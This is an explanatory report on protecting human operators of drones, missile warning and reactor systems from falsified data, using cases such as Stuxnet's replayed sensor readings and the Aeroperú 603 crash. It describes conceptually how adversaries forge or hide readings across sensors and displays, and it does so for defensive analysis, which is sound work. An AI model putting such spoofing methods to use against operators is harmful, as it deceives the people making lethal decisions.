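# Out-of-band confirmation and source diversity as defenses for operators facing falsified data

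## Why is human approval weak when the data behind it may be falsified?

Armed forces set up many dangerous systems, from armed drones to nuclear missiles, to act only after a person, the operator, approves. The operator seldom sees the target directly and relies on readings, pictures, messages and orders that arrive over a network. An adversary who controls the network can alter or invent them. Unlike honest errors, falsified data are chosen for their effect. An operator who relies on them can follow every rule, act in good faith and still approve the wrong thing.

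Most of the defenses rely on out-of-band confirmation and source diversity. Out-of-band confirmation means checking a message through a channel that shares no equipment, software or credentials with the one that carried it, for instance by calling a commander on a known number about an order that came by data link. Source diversity means using several sources that differ in physical principle, maker, route and staff. These differences are meant to rule out a common cause, which is a single fault or attack that corrupts several apparently separate sources at once.

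### What governments have promised

Most public commitments on AI and weapons concern the person who decides. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, traces the American commitment to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States committed to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Vaddi says he "wouldn't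 call it an agreement". The 2024 statement leaves out the word "informing", and he describes it as simpler and less expansive than the American original.

The talks in Shenzhen in November 2026 did not restore it. In Xinhua's official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, with no mention of weapons. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint statement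 opening a dialogue on nuclear risk, but it laid out no steps for managing that risk, as Xiaodon Liang notes in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Even if every government keeps these promises, the person deciding still relies on whatever the network displays. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report for the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn that a human in the loop "may be a necessary but insufficient approach", because AI and other new technologies can undermine the information on which humans decide. Several of the 32 experts they interviewed feared "good decisions based on bad information". The report collects a range of views rather than a consensus, so it is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how likely those problems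 are.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, finds the Biden–Xi consensus encouraging but thinks it overshadows the harder problem of false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Much of that information starts in ordinary sensors and intelligence systems outside the formal nuclear chain, and leaders may not know that AI has shaped it.

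### From sensor to approval

A drone strike is a simpler case than a nuclear launch. An armed drone circles above a road at night, and its camera records a truck. A radio or satellite link carries the image to a ground station, where software identifies the truck as a rocket launcher. An operator sees the result on a screen and approves or refuses the strike.

An adversary can falsify data before any computer processes it. A heated decoy will fool an infrared camera that works perfectly. Someone with access to the camera during manufacture or repair can also change its settings so that it reports wrong values with no sign of a fault.

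On the data link, an intruder can swap the image or, with less effort, leave the image alone and change the position that comes with it. The operator then sees a real truck but is given the wrong road. The usual protection is authentication, which proves that a message comes from the person or device it names and that nobody has changed it on the way. Authenticating the link does not protect against falsification on board the craft, however. Vanlyssel, Sobrados and colleagues (2025), in *SpyChain*, simulated a small satellite with tampered components and found that the false telemetry from those components blended with genuine telemetry at the ground station.

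At the next stage, processing, far fewer people now handle the raw material. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the Maven Smart System, the US military's software for finding targets in sensor data. With it, a cell of twenty people performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly received in minutes what used to take hours or days. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces the shift from the bombsights of the Second World War to guidance kits that need only coordinates from the operator. The speed is a military advantage, but the smaller staff leaves far fewer people who might notice that something looks odd if an adversary corrupts the software or the records against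 which it compares an image.

Because the display is the last machine between the data and the operator, an intruder who controls only the screen can falsify what the operator sees without touching the camera, the link or the software. Engineers who inspect those will find nothing wrong. Presentation can also influence the person deciding. One expert interviewed by Shaw and colleagues worried that a polished briefing from a language model could lead a president to assume that subordinates had already applied their judgment to its contents.

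Researchers have studied the operator's role mostly as a problem of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 people through a simulated drone mission. Participants watched a rapid series of aerial images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to recall which symbol one of the images had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random, though participants did not know this. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The researchers made the memory task hard on purpose and did not intend it as a model of real targeting procedure. However, random advice is less harmful than an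 adversary's would be, because an adversary would contradict the operator only where the operator was right.

Soldiers may be less prone to automation bias than civilians. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target-identification task with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias, which is some evidence that training helps, although they were volunteers from one course and had not yet served as officers.

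Even well-calibrated trust can leave an operator open to falsified data, because it is based on a system's record, and false data that arrive through a reliable system benefit from that record. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. False data may therefore be most likely to deceive operators when they come through the most reliable systems. General suspicion doesn't solve the problem either. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had, by Kahn and colleagues' account, identified the aircraft correctly, and the crew rejected the identification. Operators need a way to tell accurate readings from false ones, which neither trust nor suspicion provides.

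### Three things an operator needs to know

An operator deciding whether a strike is right faces three separate questions: whether the picture of the world is true, whether the order is real, and whether the weapon will wait for the operator's consent. Any of the three can fail while the other two hold. A genuine commander can order a strike on a truck that someone has disguised as a launcher on the screen. An intruder can send an order to strike a real launcher when the actual commander wants to hold fire. Or the picture and the order may both be sound, but a corrupted weapon computer fires before the operator has decided anything.

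| What the operator needs to know | How it fails in the drone case | Defense that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the picture true? | A farm truck appears as a rocket launcher | Physically separate sensors; independent observers |
| Is the order real? | An intruder sends the order in a commander's name | Confirmation by voice or in person |
| Will the weapon act only on consent? | The missile leaves before the operator approves | Release hardware kept off the network |

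Release hardware means the switches, locks and circuits that must physically change state before a weapon can arm or be released. The best-known example is the coded locks inside nuclear weapons. Independent observers are people who can see events without relying on the operator's network, such as a patrol near the road.

None of these defenses can replace the others. Even a perfect lock does not help if a deceived operator willingly opens it. A telephone call can confirm that the commander gave the order, but the commander may have seen the same false data. Observers come closest to covering two rows of the table, because a patrol that sees a farm truck gives the operator reason to question even a genuine order.

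### Provoking an act and hiding a danger

An attacker can falsify data to provoke a wrongful release, by inventing a launcher, or to hide a real danger, by erasing a launcher that exists or making true reports of it look doubtful. Shaw and colleagues describe both aims at the presidential level, where false information might prompt a mistaken nuclear retaliation or undermine a president's belief in reports of a real attack. They add a variant of the second aim, in which the president comes to doubt the readiness or loyalty of the country's own forces.

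With a fixed number of sources, a rule that makes it harder for an adversary to fake an attack also makes it easier to hide one. If *n* sources watch for an attack and *k* of them must agree before anyone acts, the adversary must corrupt *k* sources to fake an attack. To hide a real one, the adversary must silence *n* − *k* + 1 sources, so that fewer than *k* still report it. When two sources must both agree, faking an attack takes two corruptions and hiding an attack takes only one. (Missile warning has a rule of this sort, dual phenomenology, under which two sensors that use different physics should both detect an attack.) If either source alone is enough, faking takes one and hiding takes two. If two of three sources must agree, each takes two. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so the only way to make both faking and hiding harder is to add sources. This assumes that corrupting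 one source doesn't make it easier to corrupt the next.

Release hardware helps with only one of the aims, because a lock can stop a weapon from being released but cannot alert anyone to an attack that the screens don't show.

In the best-documented case of falsified readings, the false data hid a real problem. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, was malicious software aimed at the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) reconstructs two versions from the code. The earlier version took over the controllers of the system that protected the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the real pressure. The control-room screens showed normal operation. The data feeding any automatic alarms also looked normal because the alarms relied on the same controllers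 as the screens, which made those controllers a common cause of failure for both. The code could enter the plant on a technician's laptop or a memory stick, without an outside connection.

Popular accounts often attribute the replay to the later version, which attacked rotor speeds, but Langner corrects them. The later code suspended the normal control program, so any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last ordinary values. It was also less well hidden, because slowing a hall of centrifuges almost to a stop and speeding them up again makes a noise. Staff could have heard it without relying on the infected equipment if they had taken off their protective headsets.

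How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain, but its deception is much better established. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* reports that a major problem affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges in one module of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. But up to ten percent of these centrifuges broke each year in normal use, and Langner allows that the trouble inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause. He also thinks the pressure attack was meant to wear the centrifuges out early and avoid destroying them suddenly, which would have revealed the attack.

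### Three levels of access

How well a defense works depends on how much the adversary controls, and it helps to fix three levels.

At access level 1, the adversary controls one data feed, such as the drone's camera link. The other feeds have not been falsified, so an operator who compares the feeds has a fair chance of noticing the conflict.

At access level 2, the adversary controls the whole network. Every image, map and message on the operator's screen is suspect, including a second drone's video if it travels over the same network, and the adversary can make them all agree. Stuxnet came close to this for the equipment it infected, but it did not tamper with the telephones and could not hide the noise of the centrifuges.

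At access level 3, the adversary also controls the ordinary means of reaching people, such as telephones. An operator who phones the commander may hear a synthetic copy of the commander's voice confirm the false order. Shaw and colleagues report the same worry about fake audio and video of people a leader trusts. The operator can still rely on things the adversary's equipment cannot reach, such as a person in the same room, a secret the two parties agreed on beforehand and never sent over the network, or a switch with no data connection.

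The levels measure an intruder's reach, not skill. An unskilled intruder at level 2 may show operators conflicting pictures, while a skilled one at level 1 may time a single false reading so well that nobody thinks to check it against another source.

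## What makes a second source independent of the first?

Counting how many sources an adversary must corrupt makes sense only if the sources are independent. In statistics, two sources err independently if learning that one has erred doesn't change the probability that the other has. This definition is exact but hard to apply, because nobody has a long record of attacks on a given pair of sensors, and good equipment fails jointly too rarely for anyone to measure the rate. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli likewise argue that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs.

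Engineers therefore judge independence mostly by what the sources share. In the drone case, the shared element could be any of these:

| What two sources share | How one cause can corrupt both |
|---|---|
| Physical principle | A heated decoy deceives two infrared cameras alike |
| Sensor | Two screens show the picture from one camera |
| Power | One failed supply shuts down both the camera and the radar |
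| Software | The same flawed program labels both pictures a launcher |
| Supplier | One factory ships both sensors with the same altered settings |
| Route | An intruder on one satellite link changes both feeds |
| Credentials | One stolen password opens both systems |
| Staff | One analyst, mistaken or bribed, writes both reports |

The element that two sources share is often hard to see. Two maps may hang in different buildings and run on computers from different makers, but if both take a truck's position from the same database, one altered entry changes the position on both. The maps count as one source because their agreement shows only that both display the database entry correctly.

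To find what two sources share, someone has to trace each reading back to the instrument or person that produced it and list every device, program, communication link and person that handled it on the way. Anything on both lists could make both readings wrong. It also helps to disturb the first source on purpose and see whether the second changes. A change proves that they are connected, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that they are independent, because the disturbance may have missed the element they share.

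Two sources can be independent with respect to one cause and not another, and the difference can be fatal.

### Aeroperú flight 603

On the night of 2 October 1996, an Aeroperú Boeing 757 took off from Lima for Santiago with 70 people on board. Maintenance staff had polished the lower fuselage that day. To keep polish out, they had taped over the static ports, small openings in the aircraft's skin used to measure outside air pressure, and nobody removed the tape.

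The aircraft had three sets of airspeed and altitude indicators. According to *Safety Recommendation A-96-141* (1996), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the captain's and the first officer's sets each had their own computer and their own probe for measuring the pressure of the oncoming air. The standby airspeed indicator had a separate probe and needed no computer. But all three sets depended on static ports, and investigators found tape on the three ports on the left side. The separate equipment gave good protection against a computer failure but did not protect against the tape. Ladkin, a computer scientist who collected the early evidence on the crash, noted that each set draws on ports on both sides through a connecting tube, so tape on the left alone would have degraded all three.

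The blockage was probably partial. Air that leaks slowly past tape makes the instruments lag, so they read too low in a climb and too high in a descent. The altimeters stuck at first but then began to move plausibly, so the crew would have found them harder to dismiss than altimeters that never moved.

Within minutes the pilots knew that something was wrong with their instruments, and they asked someone outside, as a cautious operator should. In the cockpit transcript reprinted in Albright's case study of the flight, the first officer asked the controller whether they were at 4,000 feet, and the controller confirmed it. A minute later the first officer reported 7,000 feet on the altimeter, and the controller agreed again. But the controller's figure came from the aircraft's transponder, which radios the aircraft's own altitude reading to the ground, so it depended on the same blocked ports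 as the altimeter.

The radio call went over a separate channel that nothing had interfered with, and the person at the other end was honest. But an out-of-band confirmation can still add nothing if the person giving it relies on the same data as the person asking.

The same controller's screen also showed an independent figure, the aircraft's ground speed, which came from its movement across the radar and not from its instruments. At one point he gave the pilots a ground speed of 220 knots while the cockpit indicators showed 370. Only an extreme headwind could have explained that gap if the indicators were right, but the pilots didn't conclude that the indicators were wrong.

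For altitude, the independent source was the radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the surface below and does not use air pressure. It drives the ground proximity warning system, which called out "too low, terrain" 22 times in 45 seconds about eight minutes before the crash. Tests after the accident showed that both devices had worked normally, according to *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, SKYbrary's summary of the official report. The stall warning, which relied on vanes that sense the angle of the airflow, was genuine too.

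The captain took the ground proximity warnings as false because they contradicted an altimeter reading that the controller had wrongly confirmed several times. Fear of Landing's *"It must be fictitious!" Aeroperu 603* similarly observes that, at the start of the flight, the pilots stopped worrying about their height and turned to other problems once they thought they had independent verification of it. They might have been safer if they had never asked the controller for their altitude.

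The crew also received false warnings along with the real ones. The overspeed alarm sounded because the indicated speed was far too high, and for a time the stall warning sounded too, although an aircraft is unlikely to be dangerously fast and dangerously slow at once. The captain believed the overspeed alarm and called the stall "fictitious". A terrain warning seemed absurd over the sea, and when the first officer checked, the controller truthfully told him that they were over water. The terrain warning stopped when the aircraft drifted up through 2,500 feet, beyond the radio altimeter's range. This looked to the crew like proof that the warning had been false, because their altimeters had shown level flight all along.

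Less than a minute before the aircraft hit the water, the first officer asked again for their altitude, and the controller gave 9,700 feet. Everyone on board died in the crash, which Peru's Accident Investigation Board timed at 01:11:30, about half an hour after take-off.

The board's report blamed the maintenance staff and the crew for missing the tape, the captain for disregarding the terrain warnings and the radio altimeters, and the first officer for not pressing his doubts harder. (Early press accounts, which Ladkin reproduces, had the crew flying by radio altimeter until the controller's figure misled them, but the final report does not support this.) The blame is understandable, but three altimeters and a controller gave the captain the same altitude, and only one device gave a different one. He went with the majority. To choose correctly, he would have had to know before the emergency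 that the four matching figures had a single origin and that the fifth did not share it. Some of the board's recommendations address this gap by telling the airline to rely more on the radio altimeter and to write special procedures for flights with doubtful air data, including how to use alternative instruments.

The first officer had also asked for another aircraft to fly alongside, which would have independently established their height and speed. It was on its way but needed about 15 minutes to reach them, and they hit the water 11 minutes after he asked.

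More careful people have made the same mistake. *Aircraft Altimeter Failure* describes a pilot whose first altimeter showed 27,000 feet and whose second showed 29,000. Instead of relying on his own screen, the controller asked another agency for an independent check. The agency's reading matched the first altimeter, but the second was correct. Both radar displays showed the altitude sent by the transponder, which took it from the first altimeter.

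### How much does a shared cause cost?

A simple formula shows how quickly shared causes use up the benefit of a second source. Suppose each of two sources errs with probability *p*, and a share *b* of those errors comes from causes that strike both at once. Common errors then occur with probability *bp*. Each source makes its own separate errors with probability (1 − *b*)*p*, and the chance that both do so together is the square of that. The probability that both sources err is therefore about

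*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

If each source errs once in a hundred times (*p* = 0.01) and a tenth of those errors are common to both (*b* = 0.1), the probability that both err together is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. That is about eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the sources were fully independent. Common errors account for over nine tenths of the joint errors. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model.

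A third source of the same kind hardly helps. If the common causes affect all three, the chance that every source errs falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. With two sources, halving the share of errors that have a common cause, to 0.05, lowers that chance to 0.00059. An operator who can afford only one improvement should usually separate the existing sources rather than buy another. But the separation has to be thorough. Even if only one error in a hundred has a common cause, the two sources err together about twice as often as independent ones would.

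The formula also leaves out that shared errors tend to agree, so they are less likely to make an operator suspicious than separate errors, which often disagree. Changing the air-data source had failed to settle the readings for good, yet four minutes later the Aeroperú first officer was reassured that all three speed indicators matched.

Everything therefore depends on *b*, which is hard to estimate. The best-known test of the obvious approach, published in 1986, found evidence against assuming that *b* is close to zero once each shared element has been removed.

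### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority result. The method borrows from hardware, where spare parts work well because parts wear out at different times. Programs fail because of design mistakes rather than wear, and NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that these mistakes do not necessarily occur independently.

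Engineers were relying on the method by the mid-1980s. Two programs controlled the flaps and slats of the Airbus A310, and two controlled railway signals around Gothenburg. If the railway programs disagreed, the signals turned red, which is a safe default for trains. An operator who may be under attack does not always have a safe default when sources disagree.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, obtained 27 versions of one program from students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether they came from a threat that called for launching an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. The researchers accepted each program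 only after it passed its own set of 200 random test cases.

They then ran every version on one million further cases and compared the output with that of a reference program that had already been tested on several million. Each case produced 241 results, and any wrong result counted as a failure. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and on average a version failed about 7 times in 10,000 cases.

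Based on the individual failure rates, two or more versions would have failed on the same case about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two occasions eight versions failed together. The statistical test put the result about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts, too far to be explained by chance.

Some of the pairs are more striking than the total. In one pair, written at universities on opposite sides of the country, the Virginia program failed 323 times in the million cases and the Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together, but the Irvine program failed in all 323 cases where the Virginia program did.

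The students had made similar mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard for all of them. Four versions compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, that the angle between them can be 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

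These programs shared a specification, but the researchers had taken it from an earlier experiment that had exposed its ambiguities, and they did not think it caused the common faults. The programmers also shared the problem itself and the ways people tend to get it wrong. Any list of shared elements should include this one, which is the hardest to remove. For example, two intelligence analysts who have never met may misread a clever decoy in the same way.

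The experiment was limited to short programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson did not generalize beyond the one application. Separate versions still helped considerably. In figures Knight and Leveson published later, three versions voting together failed in an average of about 40 in a million cases, against 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the individual rates would imply about one failure in a million for the three together.

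The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process, not N-version programming as they practised it. They pointed to their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare, and argued that more rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted identical faults but had never tested whether the programs failed on the same cases. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and the failures are what matter in a voting system. They also noted that the UCLA specification had prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the six programs had little room to differ.

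The reply is partisan and quotes the critics only to rebut them, but it has the better evidence on the central point. A NASA group tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, was a member of that group. Nobody had compared development methods under controlled conditions, so it remained unclear how far better development could reduce the common failures.

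The question has recently become practical again because language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. If one model writes all the versions, they share an author, unlike the 27 student programs.

### What reactor regulators ask for

The nuclear power industry has the longest experience of turning these concerns into rules. A reactor's protection system must shut the reactor down when readings become dangerous, so plants have several redundant channels. Modern plants use digital equipment for much of this work, and channels that run the same software will have the same bugs.

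The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for its staff reviewers, treats redundant channels as potentially vulnerable to a common cause of failure if they have identical requirements, designs or software, or if they have unidentified dependencies, especially where they are connected or share resources such as networks, controllers, power supplies and display stations. According to the guide, a common cause can block a safety function when the plant needs it or trigger one unnecessarily. These harms correspond to an adversary's two aims, hiding a danger and provoking an action.

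The remedy is to add diversity to redundancy. A long-standing design criterion calls for different functions, components or principles of operation as far as practical. Another requires two independent ways to control the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles, one of which must use control rods. NRC policy also calls for displays and manual controls in the main control room that are independent of the safety computers and differ from them in design. If the computers fail together, the operators can still see the plant's vital readings and start the safety systems by hand.

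This last requirement is the most useful of the set for an operator who fears falsified data, because it calls for both a separate way to observe the plant and a separate way to act on it. The control room at Natanz had no separate way to observe the plant during the earlier Stuxnet attack.

One weakness of the guidance as a model is that it gives reviewers no reliable measure of how much diversity is enough. The NRC has published a method for scoring diversity, but nobody has benchmarked it, and the guide advises against relying on it alone, so reviewers have to use judgment. The rules also became more flexible in 2023, when the commissioners approved, with edits, a staff proposal to let applicants argue from risk analysis, including for designs with no diverse automatic backup. The NRC is still developing its approach, and in March 2026 it released two draft volumes of *Protecting Against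 Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

The guide's more serious weakness for this report is that it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a hidden design defect and triggers it on purpose. It considers only whether ordinary plant conditions might trigger the defect.

### When an adversary forges the agreement

The fraction of accidental errors that two sensors share, *b*, doesn't predict how often an adversary will falsify both. Even if the sensors share only a tenth of their accidental errors, an adversary will look for whatever causes that tenth and attack there, so nearly all successful forgeries will affect both sensors.

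Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, shows what this does to a unanimous alarm. Take a warning post whose sensors never miss a real attack, and suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given occasion is 1 in 10,000. Let *f* be the chance that an adversary has forged all the sensors together when there is no attack. If every sensor reports an attack, the probability that it is real is

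0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × *f*)

Ten million occasions include 1,000 real attacks, and each one sets off every sensor. If *f* is 1 in 1,000, there are also about 10,000 joint forgeries, so only 9% of the operator's roughly 11,000 unanimous alarms are real. If *f* is 1 in 1,000,000, there are just 10 forgeries, and 99% of the alarms are real.

The alarm has raised the probability of an attack about nine-hundredfold, to nine percent. That is ample reason to look further, but a poor basis for releasing a weapon.

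The formula does not include the number of sensors, so ten sensors that an intruder can forge through one network leave the operator at 9%, the same as one sensor would. Extra sources help only as far as they lower *f*, and *f* must be well below the chance of a real attack before agreement among sources is good evidence. When the two are equal, a unanimous alarm is as likely to be false as true.

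It is also easy to overestimate how fast *f* falls. Suppose that an adversary attempts a forgery on 1 occasion in 100 and succeeds against any given sensor 1 time in 10. For a single sensor, *f* is 1 in 1,000. One might expect a second sensor, with nothing in common with the first, to bring it down to 1 in 1,000,000. But an adversary who sets out to fake an attack will go after both sensors on the same occasion, so the decision to attack is itself a common cause. The second sensor reduces *f* only tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. Under these assumptions, the probability that a unanimous alarm is real develops as follows:

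| Number of sensors | All on one network | Separate, but one adversary attacks all | Forgeries fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 9% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 9% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The middle column is the realistic case for a well-designed system, where four separate sensors are needed to match the result a naive calculation gives for two. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that an adversary who breaks into one sensor learns nothing about the next.

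The percentages only illustrate the reasoning, because nobody knows the true probabilities. The calculation also covers only false reports of an attack. It assumes that the sensors never miss a real one, which doesn't hold if an adversary can silence them.

A crisis makes it harder to judge whether an alarm is real. An attack becomes more likely, but so may forgery, because an adversary who wants to provoke a mistaken launch has strong reason to choose such a moment. Operators may feel that an alarm deserves more belief when war seems near, but that is right only if the probability of an attack has risen by a larger factor than the probability of forgery. If both rise tenfold, the probability that a unanimous alarm is real stays at 9%.

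A new source lowers *f* to the extent that forging it requires something the others did not, such as entering another building, imitating a different physical effect or corrupting another person. Voting among sources depends on the same separation, because it can reject false sources only while they are few enough. Missile warning systems pair infrared satellites with radar for this reason, although both can still depend on a single computer that merges their data.

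## How does missile warning use two kinds of sensor, and what happened in the false alarms?

Two kinds of sensor can detect a ballistic missile in flight. A satellite can detect the infrared glow of the missile's motor while it burns. Some minutes later, the missile climbs into view of a ground radar, which picks up an echo from its body whether or not the motor is still burning. The rule that both sensors should report an attack is called dual phenomenology. It works because few accidents produce both a signal like a rocket flame and an echo that moves along a missile's path. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by the two US senators who investigated that year's alarms, calls this double check a "fundamental and critical design feature" of American warning.

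According to the senators, satellites should report a launch almost at once. Coastal radars should pick up missiles fired from submarines within minutes, and the northern radars should pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and one fired from a submarine may take much less. The radar screens are therefore empty in the first minutes of a real attack, so an empty screen at that stage is only weak evidence that a satellite warning is false.

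### From the sensor to the conference call

Much of what the public knows about the procedure comes from SI 534-16, a 111-page instruction that US Strategic Command issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained it in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act, and the institute's director, Hayes, analyses it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). The released copy is redacted in places, and a newer instruction may have replaced this one, but Hayes thinks the basic design still holds. Because the instruction is a set of rules, it is better evidence of what crews are supposed to do than of how well they do it.

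The instruction divides the work into three stages. Detection means picking out a launch from background such as aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means using details such as direction and location to determine which launches threaten the United States or its allies. Notification means passing the result to command centers by computer link or voice. Crews can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but, according to the instruction, can never bring it to zero.

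Infrared data go to a control station in Colorado, which merges them into reports. A second ground site can run in parallel as a backup. The same satellites and station also serve a separate warning system for regional commanders, who accept more false reports in exchange for speed. Hayes points out that a fault or intrusion there could affect both systems at once.

The regional system rates an area "green" only if two satellites cover all of it from different angles. This stereo coverage locates a missile in three dimensions, helps identify it, and gives some protection against a stray reflection that only one satellite can see. But two infrared satellites detect missiles by the same physical principle and usually share ground software, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a satellite and a radar.

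For the strategic system, the instruction rates infrared and radar coverage separately. A rating is green if that kind of sensor covers at least 75% of the threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25% but less than 75%, and red if it covers less than 25%. Commanders can therefore see in advance where they have only one kind of sensor to rely on, and so could an adversary who learned the ratings.

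Each report travels to the command centers by a fast route and by a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. When the fast copy arrives, the computer discards the slow one as a duplicate. Using two routes helps the message get through, but both carry the same report, so an operator should not count them as two sources.

Much of the procedure is still spoken. In the regional system, the crew that first detects a launch opens a conference call, announces a missile launch report, and gives the number of launches and the country they came from. The listeners then answer in turn when polled. If someone is silent, the caller says "Nothing Heard", continues down the list, and normally tries that person again on another direct line. Polling establishes who has heard the report. The Missile Warning Center judges whether the report is true by checking it against all the information it has,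 then reads out a summary.

The provision closest to out-of-band confirmation is Voice Tell, in which sensor crews read their data aloud to the warning center, in a fixed format, if the data lines or the central computers stop working. Hayes suspects that "walkers", officers who carry information between consoles on foot, also help at such moments, though the passage that might settle this is missing from the released text. The instruction has crews start Voice Tell when the lines fail, so it may not start when data is falsified, because an adversary sending false data through the lines has every reason to keep them running.

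### How often do warnings need a second look?

In 1980 NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defense command, made the judgment. It could escalate through three kinds of conference. A missile display conference brought together the duty officers of four command posts. A threat assessment conference added senior commanders, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but according to Hart and Goldwater, nobody had ever convened one.

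| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January–June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

That makes nearly seven routine conferences a day over the eighteen months, and about two a week on possible threats. Hayes reproduces a longer series from a 1985 thesis by Barbara Marsh at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Routine conferences in that series more than doubled from their late 1970s level, and those on possible threats rose fourfold. Only six led to a threat assessment conference. No comparable recent figures are public. However, Hayes cites an estimate of six to twenty missiles in a quiet shift at the Colorado station today, and notes that current wars can add hundreds in a day.

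Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences up to June 1980, two of which concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon, as Odom told his superior at the White House that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands to train troops, and the possible paths of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

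A second sensor helps with the falling rocket body, which has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. It helps much less with the training launch, because satellite and radar would both have correctly reported a missile. The same is true of the research rocket that Norway launched in January 1995. On Russian radars it looked like the start of an American attack, and President Yeltsin said it led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Dual phenomenology can establish that a rocket exists, but someone still has to work out where it is going and why.

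### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The data came from a test scenario that had got into the live system. This alarm comes closer to a forgery than any of the others because people had written the scenario to resemble a real attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says the display had the unmistakable signature of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles.

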